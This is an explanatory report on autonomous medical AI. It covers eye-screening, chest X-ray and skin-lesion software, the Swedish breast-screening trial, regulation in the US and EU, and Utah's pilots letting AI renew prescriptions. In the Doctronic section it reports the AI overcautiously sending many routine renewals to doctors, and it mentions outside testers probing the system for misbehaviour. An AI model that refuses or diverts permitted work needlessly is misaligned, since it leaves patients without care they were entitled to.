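IDx applied for De Novo authorisation in January 2018 and received it three months later. The permission was narrow. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a reprint of the FDA's summary, clinics could use the program only for adults with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The FDA put the program in Class II and required evidence of accuracy under realistic conditions, a training programme for operators and proof that the training worked. Patients without a result had to be retested immediately or referred.

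The program still needed a way to earn money. US billing codes had been written for images that a doctor interpreted, but in 2021 a new code, CPT 92229, began to cover retinal imaging with autonomous analysis. Unlike Medicare's old fee for mammography software, it covers a reading that no doctor performs.

Digital Diagnostics also accepts liability for the program's performance in its contracts. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) says it is generally accepted that the creator of an autonomous device is liable for its performance. That may overstate how settled the law is. A contract can decide whether the maker or the clinic pays, but it does not stop an injured patient from suing both. The clinic is also still responsible for choosing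 suitable patients and following up their results.

### Results in ordinary clinics

Later studies tested whether the program improved care. The ACCESS trial randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate AI eye examination or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. All of the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the others. The AI group had the advantage of being examined on the spot, though immediate results are one of the main reasons to use autonomous software. The participants were younger than the program's US authorisation allows.

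Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues tested the program at an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had more patients than it could see (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, 2023). On 51 randomly chosen clinic days, eligible patients whom the program cleared could leave without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, all patients saw one. The specialists did not know which kind of day it was.

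On AI days the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes for each hour of a specialist's time, compared with 1.14 on other days, a gain of 40 per cent. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 of these patients an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on the others). The whole gain came from 331 visits that the program completed alone.

Those visits freed places for other patients, which is valuable in an overcrowded clinic. But the clinic did not schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease on AI days, so the trial did not show that more people got the treatment they needed. The trial also involved only three specialists, and its lead author founded the company that makes the program.

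Evidence from the United States is encouraging but less rigorous. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), Leong, Wolf and colleagues studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching an eye specialist. They did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

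*AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that another programme successfully screened 93.6 per cent of patients and referred 27.2 per cent to ophthalmology. The cost per diagnosed case fell by about 52 per cent, mostly because patients and their carers spent less time and money. As with Sedasys, much of the saving went to people other than the clinic that had to buy the equipment.

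### Why few systems followed

By mid-2026 the FDA had cleared three autonomous systems for diabetic eye disease: LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. EyeArt and AEYE-DS could use the 510(k) route because IDx-DR had established the category.

The makers of AI systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor have published substantial evidence. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of EyeArt on stored images from 101,710 patient visits. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Digital Diagnostics has tested LumineticsGo,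 which succeeds its earlier product and needs only one photograph per eye from a cheaper handheld camera.

Autonomous diagnosis has not spread widely. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its program, but Hunt and colleagues write that even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1 per cent of the patients who could benefit. They say other systems did not quickly follow IDx-DR because of complex regulation, uncertainty and risk. The necessary prospective studies can cost tens of millions of dollars, which few academic groups can afford.

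All three US systems look for diabetic retinopathy because it is unusually well suited to autonomous diagnosis, not because of cost or regulation. Doctors agree on how to grade it, a few photographs contain most of the necessary information, and a missed case can usually wait until the next test. A chest scan, by contrast, may show any of dozens of diseases, some of them urgent.

Another reason for using autonomous systems is a shortage of people to do the work. Abràmoff, who founded IDx, says in Digital Diagnostics' *Can AI Close the Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Gap?* that these systems are "always meant to be where the eye specialist cannot be". Experience in national screening programmes supports this explanation. EyeArt detected 95.7 per cent of referable disease in a study of 30,405 screening visits in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. But England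 already has trained people to grade the images, and Retinal Physician reports that, apart from Scotland, national programmes have not widely adopted such software.

Hunt and colleagues also consider another route for general AI models, in which state medical boards could license a model for one task, much as they license physician assistants, after testing its accuracy on that task. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, had a sensitivity of 88 per cent but a specificity of only 63 per cent. It dates from 2024, so its score provides little evidence about current models. Under their proposal, a licensed model would only assist a clinician, at least at first.

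### Chest X-rays and skin lesions in Europe

In Europe, autonomous AI has spread beyond eye care. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays by itself. A hospital first runs the program on past X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it work alone.

A Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients in 2023. The program flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent, which is lower than the 99.9 per cent reported elsewhere. Only one of the ten X-rays it missed showed a critical problem. The hospitals' original reports had missed far more abnormalities, although many of these were minor or already known.

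Caution limited the program's usefulness. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have spared radiologists from writing about 8 per cent of their reports. That share could be higher in a clinic where most patients are healthy. In 2026, radiologists debating full autonomy still cited ChestLink as the main European exception.

Britain has gone further with skin cancer. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, classifies magnified photographs of moles and other lesions that family doctors have urgently referred to hospital. If it finds nothing suspicious, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist examining the images. Dermatologists at first checked these decisions, but some hospitals, including Chelsea and Westminster in London, later dropped this requirement.

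In 2025 DERM received European Class III certification for autonomous use. That May, NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, recommended it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. One of NICE's concerns was the shortage of data on people with black or brown skin. As with cervical smears, most of the people tested do not have cancer, so the informative figure is the share of cancers the program misses. Hospitals can learn this only by following up discharged patients.

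### Breast screening in Sweden

Radiologists stayed in charge in the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

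The investigators published the final results in January 2026, including "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

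AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent without making screening less accurate. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the investigators aimed to show only that AI was not substantially worse, and they did.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly for the women ever to notice them, while others might not have been noticed until after the trial's follow-up ended. Later rounds of screening should help distinguish these possibilities.

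MASAI's random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than the early US studies of mammography software. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial could not show what would happen if AI alone cleared the lowest-risk women. Sweden's screening programmes could use the results to justify replacing the second reader, but they would need another trial to justify replacing the first.

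### The evidence behind 1,357 devices

Most AI devices have much less evidence behind them than IDx-DR or the program used in MASAI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Twelve of these had posted results, and three had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

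Radiology had 1,059 of the devices, but only three of those had linked trials. Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 or fewer participants, and companies sponsored 32. Most measured accuracy or a similar substitute for patients' health. But doctors' use of an accurate program may not benefit their patients, as the history of mammography software shows.

The count probably misses some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and did not systematically search for unregistered studies. This method could easily miss a trial that began after a device was cleared. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* relied on the summaries themselves and found that 33 of 717 radiology devices had undergone prospective testing. That is about 5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in the newer study. Both figures are low,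 but the gap shows that a device without a registered trial may still have been tested.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Many ordinary devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance without clinical trials, so the weak evidence may be due more to that route than to AI. For some products, such as software that sharpens a scan, a trial measuring deaths would make little sense.

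These figures do not identify which devices work autonomously, so they cannot be used to directly compare devices that advise doctors with devices that act unattended. The histories of individual devices suggest that regulators require more evidence when no doctor will check the result. IDx-DR needed a prospective trial with novice operators, while 97 per cent of the 950 AI devices authorised by June 2024 used the 510(k) route, usually with much less demanding testing.

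Weak software can do harm even when a clinician is present. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 per cent of patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Staff may learn to ignore so many alerts, as with infusion pumps.

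New devices are also arriving faster than researchers can run trials. In *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, Golshani and Joseph (2026) count 331 AI authorisations in 2025. By the time a long trial ends, the version it tested may no longer be in use.

### Locked algorithms and change plans

IDx-DR's algorithm was locked during its trial, so the results came from one fixed version. The device does not keep learning from the patients it tests, although the FDA's regulation confusingly describes devices of this kind as containing "an adaptive algorithm".

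Locking a program after its trial keeps the results applicable, but it can preserve faults. Suppose a clinic's new camera takes darker pictures, and the program begins to miss small areas of bleeding. Its maker could retrain the detectors on the new images, but the program might then do worse with the old camera. A regulatory review of every update would be slow, but with no review, patients would be left with software that nobody had independently assessed.

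In 2018 IDx and the FDA agreed a protocol that defined how large a change would require a new application. The FDA proposed a broader system in 2019, which Ho (2023), in *Implementing the human right to science*, describes as part of a shift from judging a device once to overseeing it throughout its life. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022. A "predetermined change control plan" has three main parts:

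- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the data, tests and pass marks it will use for each change;
- an assessment of the risks and how the maker will control them.

For the darker camera, a plan might require at least 87 per cent sensitivity on a new set of images, with no significant loss of accuracy for the old camera or for any ethnic group. If the retrained program passed, the maker could release it without another application; otherwise, clinics would keep the old version. The maker could not use the plan to start diagnosing glaucoma, because that would change the device's intended use.

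The value of such a plan depends on its tests. A maker that repeatedly tests updates on the same images may gradually fit the program to those images. A fall in accuracy at one clinic may also go unnoticed if nobody compares the program's results with an expert's. Abulibdeh and colleagues want hospitals to monitor performance themselves and decide in advance what would trigger a new evaluation.

### Europe's human oversight duty

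The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, adds to Europe's existing rules for medical devices by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent inspection body must review. IDx-DR, ChestLink and DERM all meet this definition.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces the duty, which requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is.

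The Act does not require a doctor to approve every diagnosis. It requires people to confirm individual results only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or bodies. A hospital using ChestLink could therefore try to comply by checking samples of the software's reports, investigating missed diseases and switching the software off if its accuracy fell. Regulators have not yet decided how much of this would be enough.

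Adding a person does not guarantee better decisions either. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The experiments covered many fields besides medicine, and MASAI shows that a carefully designed combination can work well. Hospitals need to measure the effect of oversight because it depends on what the human adds.

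They will have longer to prepare than the EU originally planned. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the deadlines for medical devices and other products, according to National Law Review. The duty will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026. The EU delayed it partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one had appeared, on how AI companies should manage quality.

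Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. Systems on the market before the deadline may have even longer. Under a grace period that the amendment clarified, they generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Makers may therefore have a reason to leave older software unchanged, even when an update would make it more accurate.

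## Language models that renew prescriptions and adjust doses, 2025 to 2026

IDx-DR and ChestLink each read one kind of image and return one of a few possible results. A large language model can hold a conversation about almost any illness, so a regulator that wants to let one act alone has to narrow the task. In October 2025 the US state of Utah agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renew prescriptions that patients already had. Doctors would approve every renewal at first and then gradually become less involved.

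Doctronic had run a free medical chatbot since 2023 and sold video visits with doctors for $39. It told the state that renewals were a good place to start because doctors often approve them without speaking to the patient. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan did so in 99.2 per cent. But urgent-care patients usually come with a new complaint, so the study did not test whether the AI would detect that a long-standing prescription had become unsafe.

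### The rules Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024 and let it suspend state rules for companies testing AI, a scheme often called a regulatory sandbox. The terms for Doctronic appear in Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would not enforce:

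- the ban on practising without a licence, when the AI authorises a renewal;
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient;
- rules on professional conduct against doctors merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals.

The agreement does not change federal law, privacy law or patients' right to sue. It limits the AI to 192 drugs in nine groups, ranging from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a patient on a drug or change a dose.

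According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of drugs the AI can renew excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also includes drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder among the exclusions. The AI cannot renew insulin, which patients inject, but it can renew glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that, like insulin, can cause dangerously low blood glucose.

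### How the AI handles a request

Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a tablet for high blood pressure. Under the agreement, the request goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a US network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
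4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Under the agreement, patients were to pay nothing for the identity check, but Medical Economics (2026) reported a $4 fee per renewal, which the company said covered the check and retrieving records.

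The fourth step depends heavily on what patients remember and choose to mention. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril, but not that a hospital found kidney disease last month. If the patient doesn't mention the diagnosis, the AI may renew a dose that a doctor would have reconsidered.

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Office of AI Policy acknowledged that missing records matter most for long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles. It also noted that pharmacists and doctors often renew drugs with little information. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from their own records, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks, because an emergency refill is a stopgap and the pharmacist may know the patient.

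The office decided not to require full medical records, partly because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse.

### From prior approval to spot checks

The agreement originally set three phases. In the first, doctors would approve each renewal for 250 patients before the pharmacy received it. In the second, they would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In the third, they would check a sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

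The state later made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must also approve the move. Prescriptions for allergy tablets therefore no longer count towards allowing the AI to renew blood thinners independently.

Reviewing a prescription renewal afterwards protects patients more than reviewing a defibrillator's shock afterwards. If a doctor spots a mistake two days into a 90-day supply, the patient can stop before taking most of the tablets. Review would protect patients much less in the third phase, because at least nine in ten renewals would never reach a reviewer.

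The numbers are small for judging rare harms. If 250 renewals contained no dangerous mistakes, the 3/n rule would show only that such mistakes probably occur in fewer than one in 83 renewals. With 1,250 renewals, the limit falls to about one in 417, which is still high for a service that might handle hundreds of thousands of requests.

The pilot was still in phase one in early July 2026. Doctors were reviewing every order, and the company expected to fully automate renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The agreement's first term ended in October. The Office of AI Policy can extend it, but it does not extend automatically.

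### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Two agreement rates then circulated, 91 and 97 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference.

The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of all cases, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests.

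| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information; second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Renew | Neither accepted the renewal | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor considered the AI overly cautious | 87 |

The 91 per cent figure better reflects how often a single doctor would have approved the renewal. The 97 per cent figure includes renewals that were approved on a second review after the first doctor held them back, but nobody reviewed the approved renewals again to check for objections. Without prior review, all 65 renewals that the first doctor held back would have gone to the pharmacy. Many of them may have been harmless, since doctors also disagree with each other.

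Both rates probably make the system look better than it is, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. A doctor working from that information can spot a bad conclusion but may not notice a question the AI should have asked. The state has begun an independent review.

The AI also sent many patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Some of the extra approvals might be wrong. Utah's AI office, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

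About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

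There is even less evidence of benefit. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Faster renewals could plausibly help, but the pilot has no randomised comparison group, and its users may be unusually organised people who would have renewed their drugs anyway.

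### The medical board's call to halt

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a clinician must check for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the treatment has stopped working at every refill (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Patients who keep renewing without these checks could stay on outdated treatment for years.

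The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask about the risks the board had listed, and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They also objected that the board had not agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

The point about doctors' approval answered the demand for an immediate halt, but not the board's deeper objection. The pilot is meant to remove that approval, and the board doubted that any renewal is routine enough to go without it.

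Doctors have a financial interest in keeping control of prescriptions, as anaesthesiologists did in sedation. But some of the objections were specific enough for the state to act on them. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and in its May memorandum the Utah Office of AI Policy proposed several changes:

- It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.
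- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor. They would also need up-to-date laboratory results and regular visits.
- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

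These proposals cast doubt on the office's statement, in the same document, that the list already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. It also set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals before they start.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, defended the pilot, with reservations, in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget reports two of them. The contract did not make clear how far Doctronic would be accountable if an error injured someone, and companies might expand an AI system's role after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

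The first worry was well founded. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office of AI Policy proposed in May that neither the disclaimer nor the cap should apply to renewals. Companies in its prescribing pilots now may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

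Every renewal also carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the state describes as responsible. The Utah Office of AI Policy says in its FAQ that licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement, which protects the named doctor from discipline for relying on the AI without contacting the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but a doctor who faces no professional penalty for relying on the AI this way has less reason to check what it does.

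Mello's second worry also has some support. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. By October 2026 Utah had also allowed another company's AI to start a treatment, although under a separate agreement with its own limits.

### Psychiatric drugs and acne creams

Utah's second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of AI Policy excluded antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and all controlled substances. Legion's AI must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

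Under Legion's agreement, the AI passes only if doctors agree with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements, and then with more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a measure but sets no required percentage. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both have fallen short of Legion's standard, although the two companies may count disagreements differently.

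The pilot with Nolla Health goes further by letting AI issue a first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app that treats mild and moderate acne in adults with creams and gels. It uses facial photographs and structured medical information to choose a treatment, and can choose only from those approved in advance. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its earlier recommendations.

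The state bars Nolla's system from prescribing tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The system must also turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18. After a severe injury or critical failure, doctors would again have to review every case in advance.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Starts and renews acne creams |
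| Doctors approve first | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Regular sample |
| Agreement required | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Nolla's task may be the safest of the three, even though starting a drug normally demands more judgment than renewing one. A poorly chosen acne cream usually causes irritation, while a blood thinner renewed in error can cause a fatal bleed. The state follows the same reasoning and is less willing to test AI where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to reverse.

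Utah had approved two further pilots by 8 October 2026, but neither had begun. August AI plans to renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness plans to design exercise programmes for women who need pelvic floor therapy.

### UpDoc keeps the dose out of the model's hands

UpDoc instead went through the FDA, which cleared its software in December 2025. The software's language model talks to people with diabetes about their insulin, but a protocol set beforehand by a doctor determines each dose change.

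A simple protocol might add two units of insulin if a patient's last three morning glucose readings average more than 130 mg/dL, and subtract four if any reading is below 70. A patient taking 20 units would move to 22 after readings of 150, 160 and 155, or drop to 16 if one of them were 65. An engineer can test every branch of these rules, and a doctor can check the arithmetic.

The model can still cause a wrong dose by passing on a wrong number. If it kept recording readings of 115 as 150, the protocol would raise a dose that was already right. But the protocol would raise it by only two units at a time and could include a maximum dose. Doctronic's AI has to judge whether a patient's whole situation makes a renewal sensible, which no such formula can capture.

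UpDoc's approach also has some trial evidence. In 2023 Nayak and colleagues reported a randomised trial of an earlier voice assistant that used a smart speaker to adjust insulin under doctors' protocols. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people using it had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of the 16 receiving usual care. The trial was too small to reveal rare dangers, but it measured patients' health rather than agreement between an AI and its reviewers.

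### What federal law allows

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves two federal questions open: whether the software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

The first depends partly on the exemption for clinical decision support. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to interpret this exemption more broadly. The 2022 guidance had favoured software that gave a doctor several options, but the new version lets software offer a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. A health professional must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently.

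If software indicates that a patient's lisinopril looks safe to renew because recent kidney and potassium tests were normal, a doctor can check the recommendation by looking up the tests. A language model's recommendation is harder to check because the reason it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. The doctor can check the stated facts, but not whether the model overlooked something else.

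The exemption fits Doctronic poorly. Its chatbot deals directly with patients, and after phase one no professional would review a recommendation before it took effect. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the main regulator of AI prescribing in Utah is therefore a state office founded in 2024.

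The FDA has not yet decided how to evaluate generative AI, which produces new text or images. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and no trial can cover every possible conversation with it. In August 2026 the agency published a nonbinding discussion paper inviting comments on devices that use such models.

A federal pilot called TEMPO lets some digital devices reach patients before authorisation. The FDA announced it in December 2025 alongside a new Medicare payment scheme for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Selected makers can supply their devices to patients in the scheme while they collect the data for an application. Like Utah's arrangement, TEMPO allows earlier access in exchange for evidence, but the FDA chooses the makers and sets the terms.

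Gerke's second question arises because federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law". Utah's pilots put a human doctor's name on each prescription, but the name becomes more of a formality as the doctor becomes less involved in the decision. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He favours licensing AI much as states license clinicians.

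In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which would let AI prescribe in its own right. An AI system would count as a practitioner if a state had authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system, so a state waiver alone would not be enough. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

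## What surveys and experiments show about trust in medical machines

Even if the law lets an AI prescribe, patients must be willing to use it and clinicians to work with it. Psychologists have studied this willingness for decades, because people often prefer human judgment even when a formula is more accurate. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than human forecasters.

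### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing an algorithm err makes people abandon it. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well past students had done. They could earn up to $10 for accuracy. Before the paid rounds, they chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine the payment.

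Before betting, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answers. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it predict better than they did. This was a poor choice, because human errors in the admissions experiments were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's.

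Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had not practised and 2.47 among those who had, a difference that could be due to chance.

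The researchers found the same pattern when 1,036 people predicted which US states had the most airline passengers, although the human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another experiment, participants who chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's backed the model more often than people who chose between the model's predictions and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people at risk of being replaced by an algorithm may be more averse to it. That would fit the resistance of some doctors, but the comparison is between two separate experiments.

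None of these tasks was medical, and participants had to use the model for all the paid rounds or none. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Most insulin controllers similarly let wearers change some settings or switch the automation off.

### The fear of being treated as average

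In the first experiment in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment and gave everyone the same information about its accuracy. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40 per cent signed up when a person would do the assessment and 26 per cent when a computer would.

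The participants were about 200 business students at two US universities, according to Insights@Questrom, a Boston University website. If half of them received each offer, the true gap could plausibly be between 1 and 27 percentage points. The experiment is still valuable because it measured a real decision, while most research in this field asks people what they would do.

In later experiments, people would pay more to switch from an AI to a human than from a human to an AI. The researchers attribute much of this reluctance to use AI to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an AI will overlook what makes a patient different from the average. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers told people that the AI was tailored to the individual or that a human would oversee its decisions.

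Critics objected in a published commentary that participants had preferred the AI whenever it was more accurate. Replying in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that people weigh whether a provider is human against other factors. In one experiment, participants chose among human and AI providers that differed in accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But accuracy ranged only from 81 to 87 per cent, and a wider gap might have outweighed the preference for a human.

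### Overrating how well we understand doctors

People also call AI a "black box" because they cannot see how it reaches a decision. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge suspected that patients understand doctors' decisions less well than they think. Their paper, *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), reports five experiments with 2,699 people in total.

In the first experiment, people rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, then explained the process step by step and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell further for the doctor, because many people discovered they could not describe what a doctor does. In later experiments, a brief explanation of each process narrowed the gap in perceived understanding and made people more willing to use the algorithm.

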